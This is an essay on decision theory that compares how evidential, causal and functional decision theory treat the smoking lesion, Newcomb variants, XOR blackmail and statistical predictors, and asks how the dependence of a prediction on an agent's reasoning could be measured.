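Few agents know every cause of their own choices. An EDT agent without this knowledge must rely on the correlations it knows about, and the same correlations can result from either a predictor or a lesion.

### One distribution with two sets of names

Yudkowsky and Soares take the beliefs that Eve, their evidential agent, has about Newcomb's problem and rename the variables to get her beliefs about the smoking lesion. The numbers stay the same, so Eve refrains from smoking by the same calculation that led her to take one box.

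Newcomb's problem and the cancer problem have the same probabilities and payoffs, but FDT gives different advice about them. So no formula that uses only probabilities and payoffs, including EDT's, can reproduce FDT's advice. Adding causal information isn't enough either. Carl, the causal agent, can also reuse his model of Newcomb's problem, including its causal graph, for the cancer problem. Only Fiona, the FDT agent, needs a new graph, because an arrow runs from her function's output to the prediction but not to the cancer. She can tell the problems apart because her graphs already contain this difference.

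An evidentialist can reply that Eve's distribution leaves out most of what a real agent would know. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a realistic model would have a variable for each of the agent's beliefs, and the renaming would have to work for all of them. Suppose the agent can also tell which way it is inclined. In the lesion problem, it notices a craving, which reveals the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, it notices that it is leaning toward taking both boxes, but the predictor was trying to foresee its final choice, which may differ from that inclination.

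| | Chance of the $1,000,000 if the agent takes the extra $1,000 | Chance if it gives up the extra $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lesion problem, agent has a craving | 1% | 1% |
| Newcomb's problem, agent leans toward both boxes | 1% | 99% |

With this one additional variable, the two distributions no longer match. Under EDT the agent should smoke, which is better by $1,000, and take one box, which is better by $979,000. Levinstein and Soares concede a related point in a footnote, that an agent can partly infer subjunctive dependencies from its conditional probabilities.

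The two problems also differ in a population of EDT agents, where nobody smokes or takes both boxes. Such a population provides no evidence that smokers have the lesion, but an agent that knew how the predictor worked would still have good reason to expect one box to be empty if it took both.

I think this is a good answer for agents that know themselves well, but it doesn't give EDT a way to detect dependence. It only makes a gene and a predictor less likely to produce the same probabilities, and an agent that can't observe its own inclinations may still have the same distribution for both.

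### A predictor that sometimes reads a gene

An invented variant of Newcomb's problem combines both kinds of correlation. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and the transparent box contains $1,000. With probability q, the predictor models the agent's reasoning. Otherwise it reads a gene that inclines people toward one choice or the other. Each method is right 90% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. The agent knows all this, but not which method the predictor used.

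The calculation needs three more assumptions. The predictor's choice of method is unrelated to the gene and to the agent's decision. The gene does not depend on the output of the agent's decision function. And nothing the agent knows about itself reveals which version of the gene it has.

Under EDT, the probability that the box is full if the agent takes one box is

q × 0.9 + (1 − q) × 0.9 = 0.9

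and the same calculation gives 0.1 if it takes both. One box is therefore worth $900,000, and both are worth $100,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. The difference is $799,000, and q has dropped out.

An FDT agent has to consider two graphs, one with an arrow from its function's output to the prediction and one without. Levinstein and Soares give a general formula for this situation, in which the agent calculates an option's expected value on each graph and weights the results by the probabilities of the graphs. Let g be the probability that the gene would lead the predictor to expect one box. Since g does not depend on the function's output, the two options are worth

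One box: q × $900,000 + (1 − q) × g × $1,000,000

Both boxes: q × $100,000 + (1 − q) × g × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms with g cancel, so taking one box is better by q × $800,000 − $1,000. When q is below 1/800 (0.00125), this difference is negative and the FDT agent takes both boxes.

| Probability q that the predictor models the agent | Advantage of one box under EDT | Under FDT | Under CDT |
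| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $799,000 | $799,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5 | $799,000 | $399,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.01 | $799,000 | $7,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.00125 | $799,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| 0 | $799,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

Suppose q is 0.5 and someone offers to reveal the predictor's method before the agent chooses. The FDT agent would pay up to $500 for this, because half the time it would learn that the predictor had used the gene and could safely take the extra $1,000. The EDT agent would pay nothing, because it would take one box whatever it learned.

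A gene can't change what a fixed function outputs, so if it influences the choice, it must do so by affecting which procedure controls the agent. The FDT calculation leaves this out. Levinstein and Soares face the same difficulty in Murder Lesion, a case from James Joyce in which a lesion makes people more inclined to shoot a despot but also makes them miss. One person in five has the lesion. Shooting is worth −30 with it and 10 without it, which averages to 2, and not shooting is worth 0. If FDT's advice controls the agent only a fraction 1 − y of the time, the advice to shoot is worth 2 × (1 − y), so having less control reduces the value of the advice without changing which advice is better. Similarly, if the chance of being in control is unrelated to the predictor's method, the advantage of taking one box shrinks by the same factor at every q and still reaches zero at q = 0.00125.

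An evidentialist's best answer is to reject the third assumption. Let r be the fraction of the gene's correlation with the choice that remains once the agent has taken account of what it knows about itself. The advantage of one box under EDT is then

$800,000 × [q + (1 − q) × r] − $1,000

With full self-knowledge, r is zero and this is exactly FDT's figure. But when q is zero, EDT recommends both boxes only if r is below 0.00125, which means the agent would have to account for all but one part in 800 of the gene's correlation. This standard is very demanding partly because the stakes are so high. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, accounting for seven-eighths of the correlation would be enough.

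An evidentialist who lacks such self-knowledge can defend taking only one box even when q is zero. As far as she can tell, one-boxers in her position leave with $900,000 on average and two-boxers with $101,000. But she can't say that this difference measures how much the prediction depends on her reasoning, because when q is zero the prediction doesn't depend on her reasoning at all.

### A letter about termites

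Better self-knowledge brings EDT closer to FDT in both of these cases. In 2015, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published a case in which it does not help. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for its honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if she received a particular letter. The letter says that either her house has termites or she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter, but not both. The predictor sends it only if this is true.

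Decision theorists call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". Yudkowsky objects in *termite dilemma* that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything.

Suppose the letter arrives and the predictor never makes mistakes. If the homeowner pays, the second statement is true, so the first must be false and she has no termites. If she refuses, she has termites. Under EDT, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so she should pay. Under EDT, she should also pay if the predictor is very good but not perfect. If 1% of houses have termites and the predictor is right 99% of the time about who will pay, her chance of termites given the letter is about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses. She expects to lose about $1,100 by paying and $500,000 by refusing.

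The picture is different for a whole town. Suppose it has 10,000 houses, 100 of them with termites, and the predictor is again infallible.

| | Every owner would pay | Every owner would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters sent | 9,900 | 100 |
| Recipients with termites | 0 | 100 |
| Total paid to the predictor | $9,900,000 | $0 |
| Termite damage | $100,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
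| Average cost per owner | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Being willing to pay changes who receives a letter. Letters go to the houses without termites if the owners would pay, and to the houses with termites if they would refuse. The same 100 houses are infested either way, so paying does not prevent any infestations.

The policy of paying costs an average of $990 here, which is $1,000 times the probability of having no termites. Levinstein and Soares get $1,000 because they subtract the payment in every state, including those in which no letter arrives. This doesn't affect their conclusion that refusing is better.

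The loss could be much larger. Under EDT, someone who received such a letter from an infallible predictor should pay any sum below $1,000,000. If the demand were for $900,000, a policy of paying would cost owners an average of $891,000. Each owner had a 1% chance of suffering the damage, and paying couldn't prevent it.

### Correlation created by selection

No common cause links paying to the absence of termites. Suppose half of the 10,000 owners would pay and half would refuse, and 50 houses in each group have termites. Across the town, whether an owner would pay is uncorrelated with whether her house has termites. But the predictor writes only to the 4,950 payers without termites and the 50 refusers with them, so among the owners who receive letters, no payer has termites and every refuser does.

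The predictor has created this correlation by choosing whom to write to. A similar thing happens at a school that admits only children who are good at music or sport. A pupil there who is bad at music must be good at sport, even if the two talents are unrelated in the general population, but learning the piano wouldn't make that pupil worse at sport.

XOR blackmail is therefore a harder test for the proposal than the gum case. Whether the letter arrives does depend subjunctively on the homeowner's reasoning. But by the time she applies EDT, she already knows that it has arrived. The link between her choice and the letter then appears as a correlation between her choice and the termites, which don't depend on her reasoning.

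CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that Carl and Fiona have each refused and turned out to have termites, and that someone then asks them what would have happened if they had paid. Carl says he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would also have lost $1,000. The letter would then have been false, although the predictor is supposed to be infallible. Fiona says she would still have had termites, but the predictor would have foreseen her payment and not sent the letter.

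### Why self-knowledge does not help

Termites, unlike the gum gene, don't influence the homeowner's desires, so introspection gives her no evidence about whether her house has termites. The tickle defence therefore doesn't apply, which is one reason Levinstein and Soares give for using this case instead of the smoking lesion. Another is that the case doesn't require an agent who is unsure of her own desires.

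Let K be everything the homeowner knows about the causes of her choice before the letter arrives, and let "pay" mean that she pays if it does. Using the same figures as before, and an infallible predictor,

P(termites | pay, K) = P(termites | refuse, K) = 0.01

P(termites | pay, K, letter) = 0

P(termites | refuse, K, letter) = 1

In the first line, EDT measures dependence correctly, because the termites don't vary with her policy. In the other two, the termites seem to depend completely on her policy. The argument that a fully self-aware agent's remaining correlations reflect subjunctive dependence was about information that travels backwards from the choice to its causes. Here the information comes from the letter, which is an effect of both the termites and the predictor's view of her reasoning. The cautious version of the proposal therefore needs a second condition, that the agent has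 not observed anything that depends on its choice.

Noticing which way she is leaning doesn't help either, because the letter is about what she finally does.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that ratification can't keep her from paying. This is right for the letter as written, which is about what she will do. After deciding to pay, she would still take a last-minute refusal as proof of termites, so she would rather pay. If the letter were about her decision, and the predictor couldn't foresee her acting against it, only refusing would be ratifiable. If she had decided to pay, she would know that she had no termites and could do better by refusing, whereas if she had decided to refuse, she would know that she had termites and that paying would only lose her another $1,000.

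Yudkowsky and Soares find only one way to stop Eve from paying, which is to make her completely certain that she won't, so that she can't evaluate paying at all. They repeat Joyce's complaint that EDT can hardly be the correct theory of choice if somebody else has to work out the best act first and then convince the agent that she will perform it.

### Defences of paying

An evidentialist can defend paying by pointing out that, among people who received the letter, those who paid lost $1,000 each and those who refused lost $1,000,000 each. This resembles the argument that one-boxers end up rich in Newcomb's problem, but it counts only people who received a letter, and who receives one depends on whether they would pay. When everyone is counted, refusers do better than payers, while one-boxers still do better than two-boxers.

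The evidentialist is at least consistent in counting this way, because she considers only people with the same evidence as her, which includes the letter but not the contents of an opaque box. But causal theorists can restrict the comparison in a similar way. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that among people who walk into a room with a full box, those who take both boxes do better. An evidentialist usually answers that people who would take both seldom find a full box. In XOR blackmail, it is just as relevant that people who would refuse seldom receive a letter unless they have termites.

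Another defence is that a rational act can come from a disposition that it would be better not to have. Schwarz calls this standard lore in decision theory and gives the example of ordinary blackmail. A man with an indiscretion to hide does better to pay hush money than to be exposed, but nobody would blackmail him if he were known to be too irrational to pay. An evidentialist could similarly say that the homeowner should pay, although she would be better off as someone who refuses. This is coherent, but two-boxers say the same about Newcomb's problem, so an evidentialist who accepts it can't simply point to the one-boxers' winnings as proof that they chose well.

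Treutlein (2017) gives a different reply in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*. If the predictor simulates the homeowner to predict her choice, she can't tell whether she is the real homeowner or the simulation. The simulated homeowner sees a letter whether or not the real house has termites. Treutlein argues that this uncertainty makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless", meaning the agent reasons as if it did not yet know its position in the problem.

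Whether this stops her from paying depends on how she reasons about being one of several observers. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation and 1% of houses have termites. On the minority view that would stop John from paying his kidnappers, seeing a letter gives her no evidence about the house, because someone sees one in every case. Her chance of termites stays at 1% whatever she does, so under EDT she should refuse. Suppose instead that she gives more weight to possibilities in which more observers see the letter. If she would pay, both the simulation and the real homeowner see it when there are no termites, but only the simulation sees it when there are. If she would refuse, both see it when there are termites, but only the simulation sees it when there are none. Her chance of termites is then about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. With $1,000,000 at stake, the difference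 is worth about $15,000, so she should still pay.

This defence also works only if the predictor's model has experiences like the homeowner's. A predictor could instead know that she follows EDT and deduce in a few lines that she will pay. This would not create a simulated homeowner who might wonder whether she was real.

A commenter on the forum discussion *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* argued that blackmail is essentially a violent attack, and that any decision theory will do badly against someone who targets its followers. This would be a fair reply if the predictor punished people for following EDT, but the predictor responds only to whether they would pay, and anyone who would refuse is safe from the predictor.

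Agents who follow CDT can lose money too. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which they lose money in expectation, and extends it to a series of choices in which they are guaranteed to lose money. This is a useful reply to causal theorists who think only evidentialists are exploitable, but it doesn't make paying for the letter any more sensible.

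### Choosing a policy before the letter arrives

An evidential homeowner who considers the letter before it can arrive should decide to refuse. Her chance of termites is 1% under either policy, so she expects to lose $10,990 if she would pay and $10,000 if she would refuse. EDT and FDT agree at this point, and she would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. If she doesn't bind herself and the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying. Similarly, a causal agent would pay to commit to one box before the prediction, but without that commitment takes both boxes afterwards.

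The homeowner could avoid having to bind herself by always following the policy that looked best beforehand, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation. Cohesive decision theory gives similar advice, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies. The homeowner can still evaluate policies with EDT's conditional probabilities, as long as she uses the probabilities she had before she saw the letter.

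This change also matters in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for a promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Ordinary EDT tells a passenger who has reached the city to keep the money. The driver would probably have foreseen this, so a person who follows ordinary EDT can expect to lose $990,000, while someone with a policy of paying can expect to lose about $11,000. But choosing by policy also requires an agent in Newcomb's problem to leave $1,000 behind even when it can see that the other box is full. An evidentialist who considers that absurd can't easily use policies to solve the termite letter problem.

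Choosing a policy in advance also doesn't help with the gum. The gene was there before the agent began to deliberate, so a policy of chewing gum is as strong a sign of the gene as chewing is. An agent that doesn't know what attracts it to gum will assign an 85% risk to a policy of chewing and a 15% risk to a policy of not chewing.

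## Predictors that work from statistics, and what a degree of dependence could be

To a functional decision theorist, a gene clearly doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, while a faithful simulation clearly does. But people usually predict one another in other ways, such as from where someone grew up or what they studied. It matters whether these predictions depend on the agent's reasoning, because EDT and CDT can disagree even when a predictor is right only slightly more than half the time.

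### A predictor that someone could build

Neal, a statistician, argues that a patient and unscrupulous experimenter could set up Newcomb's problem today, though many philosophers have dismissed it as science fiction. His predictor sorts people into sixteen categories using four yes-or-no questions about ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America and whether they are under 180 cm tall. Most habits vary from group to group, so it would be surprising if the tendency to take one box did not.

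Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor assumes that each person will do what most of their group does, it correctly predicts about 89% of two-boxers but only 73% of one-boxers. It can even out these rates by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 14% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

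Finding the percentages would be harder, since people's answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what they would do with real money. Before any such predictor existed, the experimenter would have to convince a sample of people that they faced one with a stated accuracy, and then watch what they chose. If their choices were less predictable than that, the experimenter would claim a lower accuracy to a new sample, and repeat this until people's choices were as predictable as claimed.

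Neal discusses a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that came fairly close to this. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing. The program didn't exist, but 65% of the participants took only one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new ones.

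The predictor must also remain accurate given what participants know about themselves. Someone who knows her category, and what the predictor expects of people in it, learns nothing about the box from her own choice. But if she knows only her category, her choice can still tell her something. Neal considers a case with two categories and a predictor that is right 70% of the time, in which the participant has no idea which choice is more common in either category. She should think the prediction 63% likely to be right if she knows she is in the category with 20% of the population, and 72% likely if she knows she is in the other. Both figures are well above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favor taking one box.

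### One prediction for everybody

Neal thinks that people who face such a predictor should take both boxes. He supports this with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor doesn't try to tell participants apart. It finds out what most people in some population would do. If most would take one box, it fills everybody's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Suppose the participants know that 80% of the population would make the same choice, but not which choice.

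A participant who starts out undecided between the two possibilities, and who considers herself typical, can treat her own choice as a sample of one. If most people take one box, she had an 80% chance of doing so, and if most take both, she had a 20% chance. After taking one box, she should therefore put the probability that it is full at

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she takes both, the opaque box is 80% likely to be empty. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000.

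One-boxers usually ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, but that question doesn't work here because two-boxers do better within every population. If the boxes are full, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. If the boxes are empty, two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one-boxers with nothing. An evidentialist could pool many populations, half with full boxes and half with empty ones, and find that the average one-boxer is much richer, but only because most one-boxers live in the populations with full boxes.

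FDT's advice is harder to work out. The predictor hasn't modelled this participant, but it has studied other people, and some of them may reason as she does. Suppose that 80% of the population would take one box, and that a tenth of the population reaches that choice by her reasoning. If that reasoning had led to both boxes, 70% would still have taken one, and the boxes would still be full. More than 30% of the population would have to share her reasoning before the contents depended on it. She doesn't need to be confident that so many do, because the extra $1,000 is only a thousandth of the million. FDT recommends one box if there is more than a 0.1% chance that her reasoning is that common, which anyone who suspects that many people think as she does would find hard to rule out.

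### Uncertainty about the causes

A participant usually won't know how a statistical predictor makes its predictions. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their food, religion and reading. A predictor uses some of these differences to predict choices with 80% accuracy, perhaps by looking at library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that if a participant knew the full causal story, taking both boxes would seem as obvious as smoking does in the lesion case. He reasons that because taking both boxes would be right whatever the story turned out to be, it is also right for someone who doesn't know the story.

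The philosopher John Pollock used a similar argument about a predictor that reads a gene. Anyone who took a genetic test would take both boxes afterwards, whichever version of the gene they had. Pollock concluded that they should also take both without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 for it. Arif Ahmed replied that the test changes the problem, because the choice stops being a symptom of what is in the box once the test has been taken.

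Neal says that when a lesion affects people's decision rule, EDT seems to recommend paying for a test and then smoking whatever the result. But if half of all people have the lesion and taking the test is not evidence of having it, the formula recommends abstaining and refusing even a free test, much as it recommends not looking in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. This recommendation is almost as awkward for an evidentialist, but if it is a mistake, it is a different one from the one Neal describes.

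The argument from uncertainty should satisfy a causal theorist, since the choice doesn't affect the box, whatever the causal story is. A functional decision theorist would want to know whether the story involves the participant's reasoning. Bowling scores presumably don't involve it. But Neal also suggests that the two groups in the town may have grown up with different examples of how to deliberate, and a predictor who knew those examples might be able to work out which choices they lead to.

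### Prediction by simulation

Neal doubts that any system of categories could predict choices correctly 99.99% of the time. Someone's choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such events, a predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts and surroundings in detail. On the view of consciousness he assumes, the simulation would be conscious too, and a participant couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulated one.

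CDT then recommends taking one box. The participant is equally likely to be the real person or the simulation. If she is real, leaving the other box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in place for the real person. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This calculation assumes that the simulation cares what the real person receives, and Neal thinks it would be bizarre if it didn't. But a simulation that cared only about itself would have no stake in the result, so a participant with that attitude should choose as if she were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.

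A predictor might also run three imperfect simulations and go with the majority. Neal calculates that participants would then do best to choose at random, taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The benefit is eight cents on a million dollars, but he argues that this is enough to refute the idea that a person and her simulations necessarily make the same choice.

Neal's two kinds of predictor leave out the one that matters most for FDT, which works through someone's reasoning using shortcuts and contains nothing conscious. Neal would treat even a detailed simulation like a statistical prediction if it weren't conscious, so he would take both boxes, whereas FDT recommends taking only one.

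*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that CDT handles such predictors badly. Suppose a predictor runs the same program on the same brain scan before and after a person chooses, then looks at what the person did. According to the essay, an agent that follows CDT can't learn that the two outputs and the choice agree, however often it sees this happen. That is too strong, since the agent can come to expect agreement, as any observer would. But it can't use this expectation in deciding, because neither run of the program is an effect of its act.

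### MacAskill's discontinuity objection

If FDT treats a gene and a simulation differently, its supporters need to explain how it treats the cases in between. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that they can't do so plausibly. He imagines a physical condition, like the lesion, that inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in that box. FDT treats this as a mere statistical regularity and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that another agent looks at the condition, sees that it will make the person take one box, and puts the money there. A supporter of FDT would presumably call this a prediction and take one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that an agent's involvement should matter so much, especially since the agent might barely understand what it was doing.

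He also imagines a series of cases in which the condition gradually becomes more complicated, until it is more or less a predictor. At some point FDT's advice would have to flip, so a tiny physical difference would determine whether to leave $1,000 behind.

Part of this objection applies to every theory that compares expected values. When one option slowly improves, the advice has to change at some point. CDT's advice would change in the same way if a biased coin determined whether the choice affected the box and someone gradually adjusted the bias. For the predictor that sometimes reads a gene and sometimes models the agent, FDT's advice changed when the chance of modelling passed 0.125%. That change was not strange, because the two options were worth almost the same near that point.

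A sudden change in the options' value would be stranger. If two systems either compute the same function or don't, a small change to the predictor could move the advantage of taking one box from −$1,000 to nearly $1,000,000. FDT avoids this only if dependence comes in degrees or the agent is unsure whether the dependence exists.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice changes, and argues that it changes more than once. It uses one of MacAskill's examples, a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Nationality doesn't depend on anyone's decision, so everyone should take both. A shrewd human judge of character has some insight into how people decide, but usually too little to change this advice. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent should take one box. If the agent can also tell when it is inside the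 simulation, it should take one box there and both in real life.

The essay treats a predictor that reads a gene the same way as the algorithm that checks people for the lesion, so the agent takes both boxes even if the gene matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. This answers MacAskill's case, in which an agent inspects a physical condition, because the defender can deny that adding the inspecting agent makes any difference.

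The advice about the shrewd judge seems less secure. At these stakes, taking one box is better if a different decision would have changed the judge's opinion in as few as one case in 500, and someone with insight into how people decide could surely manage that. Taking both would make sense only if the judge relied on signs of sincerity that a participant could show while intending to take both.

Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that supporters of FDT could agree to take both boxes against crude predictors. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. A supporter might also question how crude the predictors are. Perhaps a Scottish participant reasons as she does because of a story she heard as a child, and one Scot in ten heard the same story. If that way of reasoning had led them all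 to a different choice, the national statistics would have been slightly different too. As in the impersonal problem, the effect might be too small to change the prediction.

### Genes that work like predictors

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, denies that genes and predictors differ in any important way. In its main example, carriers of one gene live to 100, while carriers of another die of cancer at 40 on average. According to a predictor that is never wrong, everyone who presses button A has the first gene and everyone who presses button B has the second. The post recommends pressing A, and even says that people can choose their genes this way. It assumes that earlier events determine every choice, so choosing only carries out what was already going to happen. On this view, pressing A fixes the past in the same sense that any act fixes the future.

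The post adds that the reason to press A should weaken gradually as the predictor becomes less reliable. Suppose 60 years of life are at stake and the predictor is equally accurate about both buttons. Under EDT, pressing A is then worth 60 years more than pressing B at 100% accuracy and 48 years more at 90%, and the difference is zero at 50%. Under FDT, the difference is zero at every accuracy, as long as the genes don't depend on the agent's reasoning.

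As with the gum studies, a medical study can stand in for the predictor only if its subjects resemble people who choose after reading it. The post agrees that pressing A would be foolish if everyone who reasoned their way to A had the bad gene, no matter how many people with the good gene pressed it without thinking.

This suggests that the two problems also differ because people can escape a gene's influence by reasoning, but can't escape a good prediction that way. The gum gene made people chew before they had heard of it, but someone who knows about it can choose whether to indulge the craving. Someone who tries to outwit a predictor has to reason about how to do it, and a good predictor will have foreseen that reasoning.

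People may not be able to escape a gene's influence by reasoning, however. Suppose the studies become famous, yet every decision theorist who defends chewing turns out to have the gene, and people without it always find some reason to abstain. FDT would still recommend chewing, as it does for any gene that influences how people decide. Whether people can escape an influence affects how much of the correlation remains after they have thought about it. That matters for EDT, but it doesn't show that the gene depends on their reasoning.

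In a different version of the problem, the gene could depend on how the agent reasons. Suppose a clinic had simulated how each embryo would one day reason about gum, and had inserted the harmful gene into those whose simulations chose to chew. FDT would recommend abstaining, because the clinic would have inserted the gene based on a prediction of the agent's choice.

### Candidate measures

Accuracy is the easiest thing to measure about a predictor, but it is a poor guide to dependence. Neal quotes Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to Newcomb's problem, which was that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by always predicting that. Such a predictor would make the same prediction for every participant. Requiring equal accuracy about one-boxers and two-boxers would rule it out, but a predictor that relies on a gene could still be as accurate as one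 that models the agent.

Another measure is the probability that the predictor runs the agent's decision function. This works when a predictor either reads a gene or runs a model of the agent, but it is too strict for predictors that take shortcuts. For example, a program that proves what the agent will do never runs the agent's function, but its prediction would have been different if the function's output had been different. FDT needs the difference that the output makes to the probability of a full box.

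| Predictor | Accuracy | Chance that it runs the agent's function | Difference the output makes to the chance of a full box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always expects both boxes | 90%, if 90% take both | 0 | 0 |
| Reads a gene | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Reads a gene or runs a 90% accurate model, with equal probability | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Proves what the agent will do | Nearly 100% | 0 | Nearly 100 points |

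The last column is easy to fill in for invented predictors because their descriptions include it. For real predictors, an agent would need a test. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay proposes counting two programs as the same if knowing one's output helps in working out the other's. In his example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma run the same program, written in two languages that are identical except that capital and lowercase letters are swapped. One player is in a red room and the other is in a blue one. Each can prove that neither difference affects the decision, and so can deduce that the other will make the same choice.

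This test allows for degrees, since one output can help a little or a lot. But statistical clues also help, and the commenter doesn't want to count them. He counts only what can be deduced from the supposed output. This excludes the gene, and probably also the shrewd judge of character, whose methods nobody could write down as a proof.

The agent could instead rely on its own credence, and compare how likely a full box seems when it supposes each output. A version of the prisoner's dilemma in Neal's paper shows how this can mislead. Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, must each decide whether to take $1,000 or let the other have $1,000,000. Suppose Alice knows nothing about how often people like them cooperate, and considers every rate equally likely. If she cooperates, she should think it two-thirds likely that Sue does too, and if she doesn't, one-third likely. Now suppose she hears about other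 embezzlers, half of whom cooperated. The more cases she hears about, the less her own choice affects her estimate of what Sue will do. After about 1,000 cases, the gap between the two probabilities falls below a tenth of a percentage point, and EDT switches from cooperating to defecting, although nothing about Sue has changed. The original gap reflected Alice's ignorance of embezzlers in general.

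Credences can also link unrelated events, as they did for the agent who was unsure of the chances of an intervention and a disease. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* gives a similar example, in which rain in New Orleans is a reason to expect bad air in Shanghai because it favors one of two people's estimates of the chances of both. The essay concludes that causal graphs directly constrain objective chances, not people's credences. A graph of subjunctive dependence presumably also needs to constrain something like objective chances. Otherwise, the link in credences between rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai would count as evidence that the two are connected.

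### Whether there is a fact to measure

For predictors that examine people, the degree of dependence could be measured by changing people's inclinations before the examination. Suppose researchers randomly assigned people to be taught to reason toward one box or toward both, and the predictor then filled the box for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. Its predictions would then depend on people's reasoning by 40 percentage points. This figure would be an average, and the teaching might change more than people's reasoning, but many drug trials have the same limitations. An agent's credence would be an estimate of this figure and could be wrong.

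Two strangers who happen to reason alike can't use this method, because teaching one of them something has no effect on the other. There is an argument that in such cases no degree of dependence is correct. An agent can check its beliefs about what another program does, but not about what that program would have done if the agent's own output had been different, because the agent only ever gives one output. Two agents could therefore predict everything that actually happens equally well and never agree about how strongly their choices are linked.

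Suppose Alice is considering a commitment to cooperate. She thinks it would make Bob less cooperative, while Bob thinks it would make him more cooperative. She doesn't commit, so they both lose the benefits of cooperation and neither discovers who was right. Occasional random choices would give them some evidence, but could disrupt cooperation that was going well. A random choice also doesn't come from the reasoning that the two are supposed to share.

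Causal claims have a similar problem, since nobody sees what would have happened if they had acted differently. Researchers get around it by comparing large groups of similar people. They can do the same with a predictor that has examined thousands of participants, so the argument is most worrying for a single encounter between two unusual agents.

A correlation between a participant's choice and the prediction doesn't show that her reasoning lies behind it. Someone who thinks the dependence is real might reply that even a weak correlation must have a source. If she can already tell what the predictor will expect of her, her choice gives her no further information about the prediction. If she can't tell, the predictor must know something about her coming choice that she doesn't, perhaps because it has watched her make similar decisions. But it could also have learned this from her genetic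 test results, without any contact with her reasoning.

Even a perfect correlation can leave it unclear what depends on the agent. Suppose a trustworthy predictor tells someone that the direction she is about to turn her head corresponds exactly to the orbit of a certain asteroid. The predictor probably foresaw the movement and then searched for an asteroid that fitted. Her reasoning would then have affected which asteroid it chose, but not the path of any asteroid. Yet if she knows the rule that links the two and hasn't seen the orbit, she can learn the orbit by turning left.
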